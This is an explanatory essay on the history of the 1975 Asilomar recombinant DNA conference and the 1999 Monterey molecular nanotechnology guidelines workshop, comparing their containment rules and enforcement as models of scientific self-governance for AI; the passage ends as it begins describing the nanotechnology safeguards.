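# The 1975 Asilomar conference and the 1999 nanotechnology guidelines workshop: two attempts at scientific self-governance, and their lessons for AI

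## What were the two meetings about?

In February 1975, biologists met at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how to work safely with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They left with a set of precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, issued rules based on those precautions and made following them a condition of its grants. In February 1999, twelve people met for a weekend in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule that nobody could yet carry out. They cited the biologists' rules as evidence that a field can prepare for its own dangers.

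Both meetings were attempts at self-governance, in which the people who did the work, or hoped to do it, wrote the rules for it. Only the biologists' rules bound laboratories. In January 2017, artificial intelligence researchers met at Asilomar to write principles for their field, and the two older cases are relevant to what they can expect from such principles.

### The experiment that started the worry

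Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers join in the laboratory from different organisms and then copy inside a living cell, usually a bacterium. The usual method in the mid-1970s relied on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its own chromosome. Researchers mixed the plasmid and some foreign DNA with an enzyme called EcoRI, which cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs and leaves the same "sticky" end on every piece. The matching ends let a piece of foreign DNA pair up with the opened plasmid, and another enzyme, ligase, sealed the joins. Researchers then put the new ring into bacteria, which copied the foreign DNA along with their own each time they divided. This process, called cloning, turns a single joined molecule into a flask full of identical ones.

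The worry began before the method was complete. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs the plan that caused the worry, the doctoral project of Janet Mertz, who joined Berg's laboratory in December 1970. She meant to attach SV40 DNA to a plasmid, let the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) copy it, and put the copies back into mammalian cells to find out what each viral gene did and how the virus produced tumours. *E. coli* was the standard bacterium of laboratory genetics, but it also lives in the human gut.

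In June 1971 Mertz described the project at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and urged him to stop. He feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from the laboratory, settle in people's intestines, spread, and give some of them cancer. He had no evidence that this would happen, but nobody had evidence against it. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) prints part of a letter that Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted that month for *Science* and *Nature*. They wanted biologists to consider whether an experiment needed doing at all, and to give up some of their freedom to follow their curiosity. They never sent the letter because they were afraid that James Watson, the laboratory's director, would take it as criticism and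 retaliate.

Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz did, and she already had doubts about genetic engineering itself, apart from the risk of infection, so she dropped the project. In October 1971 David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species. That winter Berg suspended the work, and nobody in his laboratory put Jackson's molecule into a living cell. Mertz later made a similar molecule far more easily with EcoRI. When someone at a meeting in August 1972 asked whether she had tried it in *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed it in an autoclave, a pressurised steam steriliser.

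The histories disagree about what Berg intended. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he had not planned to put his recombinant molecules into bacteria. That is hard to reconcile with Mertz's project as Yi describes it, or with Pollack's 1971 draft letter, which named *E. coli*. Perhaps the Library's version fits Jackson's half of the work, since Jackson wanted to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and Mertz wanted to do the reverse.

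The danger of ordinary exposure, at least, was real. Berg had his staff's blood tested around the time of a first, smaller Asilomar meeting, held in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses. All of them had antibodies against SV40, so the natural virus had already got past whatever precautions they took. Yi mentions no illness among them. At that meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would also do harm by slowing cancer research. Even five or ten deaths, he said, might be acceptable for the lives that the research would save.

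### What a laboratory could do in 1975

Berg's restraint did not hold the field back for long, because others could work with less alarming DNA. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined pieces of two plasmids that carried genes for antibiotic resistance, and *E. coli* copied the combined DNA. By October John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with them to do the same with DNA from a frog, and the bacteria transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the first step from a gene to a protein. Cohen, Boyer and others published the plasmid work that November. Its general result, according to Cohen (2013) in *DNA cloning*, was that individual genes can be isolated and cloned in bacteria.

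A phone call could deal with one tumour virus in one laboratory. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) traces the wider "new level of concern" of 1974 to the ability to clone DNA from almost any organism. By then some biologists were writing to ask for plasmids so that they could do the tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and in Time's *Doomsday* he recalls being "really shocked".

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that called for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to specified types of experiments. They explained that the choice of bacterium mattered because *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a new piece of DNA might spread beyond the strain that first received it. They acknowledged that they were judging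 "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

When the Asilomar conference opened, the technique existed and was about to spread. A biochemist needed the enzymes, a plasmid and a culture of *E. coli*, and Boyer's laboratory had already been supplying the enzyme EcoRI to colleagues. The conference's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* forecast that laboratories without much experience would take up the work. Many of the newcomers were biochemists who, according to the National Library of Medicine, thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned the habits microbiologists use to avoid infecting themselves. There was no product yet, but there was already commercial interest. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and the *New York Times* had told its readers that bacteria might one day make insulin.

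The biologists knew little about the hazard. They had little evidence on whether laboratory strains of *E. coli* could survive outside the laboratory, and less on whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. These questions were hard, but microbiologists could design experiments to answer them. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, describe the purpose of the meeting, held from 24 to 27 February, as reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with the biohazards.

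### Molecular nanotechnology and the replicator

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea behind the Monterey workshop, molecular nanotechnology (MNT). MNT is the proposed building of products of any size by controlling where individual molecules are placed. Chemists normally mix vast numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions to produce the right reaction. Drexler proposed tiny machines, which he called assemblers, that would hold molecules and put each one where a design required it. The benefits his supporters expected included new medicines, cheap goods for the poor and diamond-like building materials 50 times as strong as titanium for the same weight. The word nanotechnology now mostly refers to materials with very fine structure, which factories already make and sell without using assemblers.

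If an assembler weighed a million-billionth of a gram, a kilogram of them would be a billion billion machines, far too many for a workshop to build one at a time. Drexler's answer was to make them replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves. If every machine makes one copy per round, the number of machines doubles each round. Starting from one machine, there are 2ⁿ after *n* rounds, so sixty rounds are enough for the kilogram.

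The fear came from the same arithmetic. Forty more rounds would turn that kilogram into more than a billion tonnes, if the machines could find the material and energy. In the scenario that became known as "gray goo", replicators escape and consume the living world to make more of themselves. A replicator that receives its instructions from outside, for instance by a broadcast signal, stops when the signal stops. An autonomous replicator carries its own instructions, and if it can also get its material and energy from nature, nobody can switch it off.

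A bacterium is an autonomous replicator in this sense, which is why the two fears look alike. A spilled chemical thins out as it spreads, whereas an escaped organism or machine that copies itself can grow in number. But *E. coli* already lived and multiplied in people, while a nanotechnologist would have to design a machine with that ability, and it was never clear why anyone would want to. James Lewis, a writer on nanotechnology, dismissed accidental gray goo as a "red herring" in a July 2009 talk, published as *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*. By then, Drexler himself had argued that efficient manufacturing never needed such a machine.

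### What existed in 1999

Two small nonprofits in Palo Alto, California, sponsored the Monterey workshop. The Foresight Institute, an educational organisation, began in 1986 and grew out of the response to *Engines of Creation*. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing was founded in 1991 to do research towards molecular nanotechnology, and it sponsored the writing of *Nanosystems* (1992), the first technical book on the subject.

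The nanotechnologists had books, designs and a series of conferences, but no one had an assembler. The workshop's sponsors acknowledged this. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the press release that accompanied the first public version of the guidelines, described full development as "still decades away". The sponsors thought this was a good reason to start. Drexler had written in 1986 that people's chances would be better if, by the time the breakthroughs caught public attention, "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out and has begun to spread".

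People disagreed about whether the machines could be built at all. Lewis conceded in 2009 that self-replicating nanotechnology remained a "visionary proposal" and that the scientific mainstream was largely sceptical of it. His remark is only indirect evidence about 1999, because he made it ten years after Monterey, but he favoured the idea and had ties to the Foresight Institute, so he had no reason to overstate the doubts. He added that none of the research due in the following decade depended on guidelines for keeping replicators from escaping. Biologists in 1975 had put experiments on hold and wanted to know when they could start them, but no researcher in 1999 had a replicator experiment to postpone.

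### Self-governance and its levers

Self-governance means that the people who do the work write their own rules, whether or not someone else later enforces them. The biologists wrote the precautions of 1975, and a government agency enforced the version that followed. This way of making rules is contested, and Mertz was one of its earliest doubters. She thought that society, rather than scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

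Written rules need something to make people follow them. The mildest means is conviction. Mertz destroyed her molecules because she thought it was right, and nobody checked. Peer pressure can also influence people who don't share that conviction, because scientists depend on colleagues for materials, jobs and reputation. Pollack's call to Berg was pressure of this kind. But peer pressure can also discourage scientists from speaking up. Pollack and Sambrook kept their letter in a drawer because a powerful colleague might have punished them for it.

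Journals can refuse to publish work that breaks a rule, which is a serious threat to an academic but little threat to a company that prefers secrecy. Funders can do more by setting funding conditions, which are rules that researchers must follow to receive or keep a grant. These conditions require no new law, but they don't bind people who pay for their own research.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies to privately funded work as well. It takes effect only after the harm occurs, and only if someone can trace the harm to its source. Insurers can give firms an earlier incentive by charging less to those that follow the rules, an idea included in the nanotechnology guidelines. The last mechanism is law, enforced by inspectors and penalties. Law binds people who never agreed to the rule, but it applies only within a country's borders and needs a legislature to act. American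 legislators at every level of government proposed controls on recombinant DNA research during the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine, none became law.

The main dates of the two stories, from Pollack's objection to the last revision of the nanotechnology guidelines, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1971 | Robert Pollack objects to Janet Mertz's plan to copy SV40 DNA in *E. coli* |
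| Winter 1971 | Paul Berg suspends the work in his laboratory |
| November 1972 | Mertz and Ronald Davis publish the simple EcoRI method of joining DNA |
| January 1973 | Biologists meet at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses |
| March 1973 | Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer clone a recombinant plasmid in *E. coli* |
| July 1974 | Berg's committee calls for a moratorium on two types of experiment |
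| 24–27 February 1975 | The Asilomar conference |
| July 1976 | The NIH issues the NIH Guidelines |
| 1986 | Eric Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*; the Foresight Institute begins work |
| 1991 | The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing begins work |
| 19–21 February 1999 | The Monterey workshop |
| June 2000 | The Foresight Institute publishes version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines |
| April 2006 | The Foresight Institute publishes version 6 |

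## How did Asilomar turn a worry into rules?

### From a phone call to a committee

When Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg on 28 June 1971 to object to cloning a tumour virus in *E. coli*, he suggested that it would be safer to put the genes into "a phage that doesn't grow in a bug that grows in your gut". Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and biologists used them, like plasmids, to carry foreign DNA into bacterial cells. Pollack's suggestion resembles biological containment, the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which became the main safeguard at Asilomar. Donald Fredrickson reports the call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning* (1991). He drew on the conference tapes and interviews, but he was also a participant, since he directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for establishing its rules.

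Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was already trying to set rules for colleagues. He had grown hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a cause of respiratory infections, and his hybrids could reproduce without help. In August 1971 James Watson, who wanted samples for Cold Spring Harbor, listed the ways he could force Lewis to supply them. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazard and take precautions before he sent the viruses. By November 1972 Lewis was asking the director of his institute how to answer such requests (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The NIH came to require a signed memorandum from anyone who received the viruses, but Fredrickson notes that some researchers broke the agreement.

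The worry became public through the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual research meeting in New Hampshire. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described there how EcoRI had let him and Stanley Cohen join two plasmids. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. Only half a day of the conference remained. The next morning, in about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine, which advise the US government, to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the request.

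In the letter, which *Science* printed in September, Singer and Söll warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". Unlike Pollack and Sambrook in 1971, they had the backing of a meeting.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, passed the request to its new life sciences division. An official there, Paul Marks, wrote that he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Singer suggested Berg as chairman. Berg picked six colleagues and met with them for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. He later recalled that Norton Zinder, a microbiologist from Rockefeller University, had argued that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

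None of the seven was a plasmid specialist. Cohen was one and had asked to join the committee, but Berg had reportedly turned him down because he wanted people who worked on cancer. When Cohen learned what the committee planned, he feared that it would restrict his field and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then invited him to sign, and Boyer and two others from Stanford signed as well, bringing the number of signers to eleven. Handler did not want the document to look like a private letter between friends. The Academy made the group an official committee, and its reviewers helped turn a draft that dwelt on the signers' sacrifice into an appeal to scientists everywhere.

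### The experiments that the committee asked colleagues to defer

The committee presented its letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* it asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, when those bacteria did not already have it. This type also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
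- **Type 2:** joining any DNA from a tumour virus, or from another animal virus, to a plasmid or to other DNA that copies itself, such as a second virus.

Janet Mertz's abandoned project was a type 2 experiment. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. The committee asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to clone ordinary animal DNA, which it thought risky because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. A biologist could therefore repeat the 1973 frog-DNA experiment without breaking the moratorium. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a detailed study written for an AI safety institute, counts three types of delayed experiment, but the committee deferred two.

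The pause was to last until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards and had settled the outstanding questions in some way, and the committee set no end date. It asked the director of the NIH to appoint an advisory group to oversee research on the hazards, work out ways to keep recombinant molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. It also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, which became the Asilomar conference.

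A printing error left a word out of the version in the British journal *Nature*, and Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, took the letter to forbid plasmid research he had been doing for years. He immediately wrote to the journal to complain that the statement was pompous. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, sent a 16-page memorandum to the signers and hundreds of other biologists, pledging to stop the type 1 experiments he had under way and arguing for tighter restrictions on some points.

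According to the National Library of Medicine, many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The pause was also short, about seven months, and scientists knew when the meeting to reconsider it would take place.

### Could the conference agree on anything?

In September 1974 the organisers set up three working groups to draft proposals before the conference. The groups covered plasmids and phages, animal viruses, and the DNA of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and yeast). The virus group misunderstood the timetable, so its members reached Asilomar on the Sunday night without a draft and wrote one after dinner.

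David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, opened the meeting on Monday, 24 February, by telling the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Berg admitted that the organisers had no experience of how to reach a decision. The virologists, plasmid researchers, phage researchers and cell biologists in the audience knew little of one another's work, and according to Fredrickson each group suspected that strangers would restrict its research.

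These suspicions came out on Tuesday morning, when Richard Novick presented the plasmid group's long and cautious report. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had discovered that bacteria mate, feared its recommendations would become legislation. Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Then Watson called for an end to the moratorium, without the report's detailed restrictions. In January 1973 he had rejected Francis Black's argument that a few deaths might be acceptable, and he had later signed the letter that began the moratorium. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

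Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard at all, even when it involved only bacteria. That afternoon he led a session on biological containment, which meant using bacteria and DNA carriers that could survive only under special laboratory conditions. A spill would then be much less dangerous, and researchers could do experiments that would otherwise have to wait for rare high-security rooms. The idea wasn't new, but many in the room now saw it as a way to restart their own research. Specialists in lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, worked late and had a design for a safer version on paper by morning.

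All but one of the virus group's members concluded in a two-page report that most experiments could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. The exception, Andrew Lewis, signed a minority report. He wanted the same moderate-risk rooms, but he also wanted researchers to wait until they had safer carriers. A day later the whole group endorsed both kinds of containment, the rooms and the safer carriers. Fredrickson describes Lewis as the cautious participant who held most steadily to his view against the prevailing opinion. The final text on tumour viruses was very close to his minority report.

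On Wednesday Donald Brown presented the report on eukaryotic DNA. His group feared that a cloned gene might make a poison inside the bacterium, help the bacterium cause disease or spread to new places, or get into the cells of a plant or animal. The group could not estimate how likely any of this was, because it thought the experiments needed to find out were themselves hazardous. It proposed the strictest conditions for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone random pieces of an organism's DNA without knowing what each piece does. This dismayed scientists who had no access to the few laboratories secure enough to do them.

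### The lawyers' evening

After dinner on Wednesday, a panel of lawyers chosen by Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, spoke. Singer praised the scientists for taking responsibility and reminded them that the public, which paid for their research, would want a say. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on taking part. He compared the technical talks of the previous days to an ordinary scientific meeting and called them "counter-phobic behavior", meaning that the scientists were coping with their fear by doing something familiar.

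Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained what might happen if someone fell ill. An injured person could sue for negligence by showing that the laboratory had not taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, a court could make the laboratory pay even if it had been careful. Either way, the court would have to decide whether the experiment was a close enough cause of the illness. Dworkin also discussed compensation for injured workers and the federal agency that regulates workplace safety. He suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might have the last word on recombinant DNA rules, a possibility the scientists came back to several times that evening.

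Fredrickson thinks that these warnings made the participants determined to show that they could finish what they had started, and showed the organisers that their text had to be definitive. Berg and colleagues, in their report to the Academy, gave more credit to the unscheduled workshops on safer carriers, and took the nearly unanimous vote as a sign that these had been useful. The two explanations are compatible, since many participants had a reason to want an agreement and biological containment gave them one that let most of their work resume. But Fredrickson was inferring motives fifteen years later, and the organisers had reason to prefer an explanation based on science to one based on fear of lawsuits.

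### The overnight draft and the vote

The five organisers, Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Singer and Richard Roblin, spent Wednesday night writing the five-page *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* (1975). Each participant had a copy when the last session began at half past eight on Thursday, and they had until noon to discuss its six sections.

When someone asked whether the participants would vote on each paragraph of the statement, Berg said he preferred a more informal way of finding consensus. Brenner pushed for a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Most hands went up. The participants next agreed that some experiments should go ahead and others should not. The discussion then grew heated over which precautions would apply to whose research. One participant complained that the statement had "prostituted" his working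 group's careful text.

When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen, as it had changed during the morning. Nearly everyone else voted in favour, with about four against.

Accounts differ on who the dissenters were. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) names only Watson and Lederberg. Grace adds Cohen, though she wrongly calls him a Nobel laureate, probably confusing him with the biochemist Stanley Cohen, who won the prize in 1986. Two more participants, Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, told Fredrickson that they had also voted no. That makes five names for "about four" hands, a mismatch that could come from a hurried count or from memory. Anderson, perhaps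 the conference's harshest critic, voted yes. He said in 1990 that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. A large majority can therefore include people who agreed only that the matter should remain open.

### What the organisers changed afterwards

The participants had left the final wording to the organisers, who revised it using the votes and written comments sent in later. A marked-up draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, dated 15 April 1975, shows some of their changes. They softened "the utmost caution" to "considerable caution" but made other passages firmer. Containment went from "a significant consideration" in planning an experiment to "an essential consideration". The draft put off "very large scale" experiments with harmful products, and the published version set a limit of 10 litres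 of bacterial culture. The organisers also changed their description of the first risk estimates from "difficult and empirical" to "difficult and intuitive", which was more candid because nobody had data from which to estimate the risks.

The organisers dropped section 5 of the provisional statement from the report because the participants had never reached it and the organisers thought its proposal suited mainly American institutions. The section evidently concerned how to check that laboratories followed the rules, because the organisers sent the Academy an outline of a possible monitoring system in its place. The conference therefore voted on precautions without debating who would enforce them. The Academy's reviewers approved the report on 20 May, and *Science* published the summary in June.

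### How the containment scheme worked

The organisers based the scheme on two principles. Researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk. Physical containment used rooms, equipment and procedures to keep organisms in. Biological containment used bacteria that could not survive in nature and vectors (the plasmids or phages that carry the foreign DNA) that could not move to other bacteria.

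The *Summary Statement* sets out four levels. Each level keeps the precautions of the one before it.

| Level | Rooms and procedures | Bacteria and vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Ordinary ones | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low risk | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; laboratory staff only; enclosed cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Existing vectors, until safer ones become available | Cloning a purified gene with a known, harmless function |
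| Moderate risk | Gloves; cabinets for all transfers; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure below that outside, so that air flows in | Ones with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory | Cloning random pieces of human or other mammalian DNA |
| High risk | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that can grow only in the laboratory | Work that could make a germ severely more dangerous |

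The organisers expected biological barriers to limit the spread of recombinant DNA more than anything else. A room protects people only while its equipment works and its staff follow the procedures, but a bacterium that needs a special diet dies after a spill even if nobody notices it. The organisers thought such strains could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Researchers who proved that a strain was safer could relax the requirements for the room, so the organisers insisted on rigorous tests before anyone relied on a weakened strain.

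The participants assigned experiments to containment levels by educated guesswork. DNA from mammals and birds went into a higher level than DNA from frogs or insects because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Researchers could clone the DNA of cold-blooded animals under low-risk conditions with the safest vector available, unless the animal made a known toxin. Once they had fully characterised a cloned piece of mammalian DNA, they could move it to less strict conditions.

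The organisers wanted scientists to put off three kinds of experiment for the time being: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made a harmful product. These prohibitions were narrower than the moratorium, which had covered two broad types of experiment, and a much larger set of experiments could go ahead under conditions. Laboratory heads were to explain the hazards to their staff before starting and train them for emergencies, and workers were to have regular health checks, including blood tests.

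### A tumour virus in *E. coli*

Mertz's 1971 experiment is a good test of the Asilomar scheme. Suppose a biologist in the summer of 1975 wants to insert all the DNA of SV40 into a plasmid and let *E. coli* copy it. Under the 1974 letter, this was a type 2 experiment and had to wait. The Asilomar scheme bans cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, but SV40 is not one of them. The rules for animal viruses therefore allow the experiment, subject to two requirements.

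This experiment requires a moderate-risk laboratory, with the gloves, cabinets and inward air flow described above, which many universities could provide at some expense. It also requires a bacterium and plasmid shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. In the summer of 1975 this second requirement was harder to meet, since the organisers reported only that researchers were working on such strains and would have them soon. So although the participants had voted to end the pause, this experiment still had to wait for a new strain.

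The biologist could start sooner by cloning only part of the virus. Enzymes such as EcoRI cut SV40's ring of DNA at known places, so a laboratory could purify one piece and test whether it turned normal cells in a dish into tumour-like ones. If tests showed that it did not, researchers could put it into an existing plasmid in a moderate-risk laboratory at once, or in a low-risk one when safer strains arrived. This gave them a reason to find out which part of a virus was dangerous before they copied it.

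### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In October 1974, the NIH set up the advisory group that Berg's committee wanted. The group first met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The organisers had not yet begun revising the statement, so the first version with official force was the overnight draft, with the changes participants made on Thursday morning.

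The group, soon known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, spent the rest of 1975 on a fuller version. A subcommittee under David Hogness of Stanford prepared a draft, and the full committee revised it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July. Many biologists wrote in to criticise the result, some as too strict but most as too lax, and a new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter rewrote it. In December the members met in La Jolla, California, with all three versions printed side by side, and voted item by item. This took longer than the one night and one morning at Asilomar, but each member could see the wording before voting, as Cohen had asked.

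The NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, printed them on 7 July. The guidelines kept Asilomar's structure but made it more precise and in some places stricter. The four physical levels became P1 to P4. The weakened bacteria, all derived from the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, came in three grades, EK1 to EK3. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with a suitable vector. EK2 required tests showing that no more than one cell in 100 million would maintain the cloned DNA under conditions outside the laboratory, and EK3 required further tests in animals to confirm this. The NIH also prohibited the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA.

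The requirements for the SV40 experiment became stricter. A biologist who wanted to clone the virus's DNA now needed either an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory, one of the very few maximum-security facilities, or an EK3 strain in a P3 laboratory. Asilomar had asked for a moderate-risk laboratory, roughly P3, and a weakened strain, without setting a numerical standard for the strain. Local committees also had to review recombinant DNA work and, according to Fredrickson, include at least one member from outside the institution. These committees did part of the monitoring that the conference had not discussed. Laboratories complied with the rules, including some that had no federal money.

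### How the NIH relaxed the rules

The organisers wrote in their summary that standards should be higher at first and that researchers should revise them as they learned more about the risks. They also asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts on infectious disease examined the public's greatest fear, that a cloned gene might turn K-12 into a dangerous gut germ, and concluded that it was not a serious hazard. Anderson and his British colleague William Smith had presented evidence for the same conclusion at Asilomar, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it.

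Even so, the NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978, nearly four years after the conference. A revision effective January 1979 lowered the containment levels for many experiments and exempted others. From 1980 researchers could do most cloning in K-12 under P1 conditions, and in 1981 the NIH exempted most of that work from the guidelines. The committee kept meeting, but its subject changed, and in February 1990 it discussed an experiment that would put a recombinant gene into cancer patients as a marker to help researchers develop new treatments. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

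## What did the Monterey workshop produce?

After three days in Monterey in February 1999, the twelve participants produced a draft set of principles and design rules for molecular nanotechnology. The public record of how they reached it is thin and comes from the participants and the two institutes that sponsored them, whereas the Asilomar record includes tapes, successive drafts and later interviews with dissenters. In version 3.7 of the guidelines, the Foresight Institute reports that the participants brought diverse views, discussed them with "both intensity and civility", and converged on a common draft, and that any one of them might have preferred more or less emphasis on a particular issue. The published accounts don't record who disagreed, about what, or whether the group ever voted.

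The participants had older material to work from. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) traces the safeguards back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and a later list of regulatory issues by David Forrest. Members of the Foresight Institute then discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. Freitas and Merkle both helped write the guidelines, so theirs is an insiders' account.

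The sponsors wanted organisations that funded molecular nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the guidelines, and researchers to regulate themselves "wherever necessary and possible". They also hoped to teach researchers about the risks and eventually to produce something useful to policymakers and the public. The participants agreed to review the draft among themselves, discuss it at wider Foresight meetings during 1999, and then put it on the web for anyone to criticise.

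They also wanted to act before governments did. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, said in a talk at Stanford University in January 2000, transcribed as *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, that officials might notice a risk and regulate by reflex. He hoped that researchers would adopt sensible controls first. He said that researchers, when asked informally, usually expected the technology between 2010 and 2020. The sponsors wrote of decades in their press release that June, so there was no single estimate of how long they had to prepare.

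### A participant's account

Greg Burch, a lawyer who took part, gave the frankest account of the weekend. In November 1999 someone on an internet mailing list asked whether ordinary organisations could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. Burch replied in *NANO* (1999) that the group's best suggestion had been to imitate the self-regulation of genetics in the 1970s. The group had proposed a ban on releasing autonomous replicators into the environment and some technical safeguards against mutation.

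He then wrote that the group "was not optimistic" that these measures could reliably prevent a disaster. The group expected people to develop weapons before effective defences existed. They hoped at most to delay a disaster until defences caught up, and Burch called the period between weapons and defences a "zone of danger" of unknown length. In a second message that evening, he explained that even the first assemblers could make weapons much simpler than gray goo.

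Version 3.7 does not mention a zone of danger. In it, the Foresight Institute wrote that the guidelines should cover most of the risks of normal development and reduce the risks of abuse "as much as possible". Burch was only one participant, and he was writing nine months later, but he supported the project and had little reason to make it look weak. His account also fits the notes for a session that Merkle led in May 2000. According to those notes, in the Foresight Institute's programme *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), technical safeguards could effectively eliminate accidental gray goo, but nanotechnology weapons would require active countermeasures.

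### The rules in version 3.7

Version 3.7 lists eight general principles, seven principles for development, and six guidelines for the design of devices. The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The word "must" appears in only one other item, which calls for legal liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution for accidental or deliberate misuse.

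Elsewhere the drafters used weaker words. They "discouraged" evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system and mutation outside sealed laboratories, which left researchers free to study mutation inside them. Developers "should attempt" to consider the environmental consequences of their work. The drafters were already concerned that diamond-like materials might not break down in nature and that consumers might have no way to recycle the products.

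The drafters wanted any future regulation to be specific, with clear mandates for regulators and fair methods of inspection, but also the minimum necessary. Martine Rothblatt, an attorney who commented on the guidelines, thought these aims were in tension, because regulations grow longer as their authors try to cover every case. The drafters could have answered that a long rule may still restrict very little, but they had not yet written any rule detailed enough to test this.

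### How the safeguards would work

The best-developed part of version 3.7 is a list of safety mechanisms that designers should build into their machines. The drafters thought it important enough to print twice, in the general principles and in the design guidelines.

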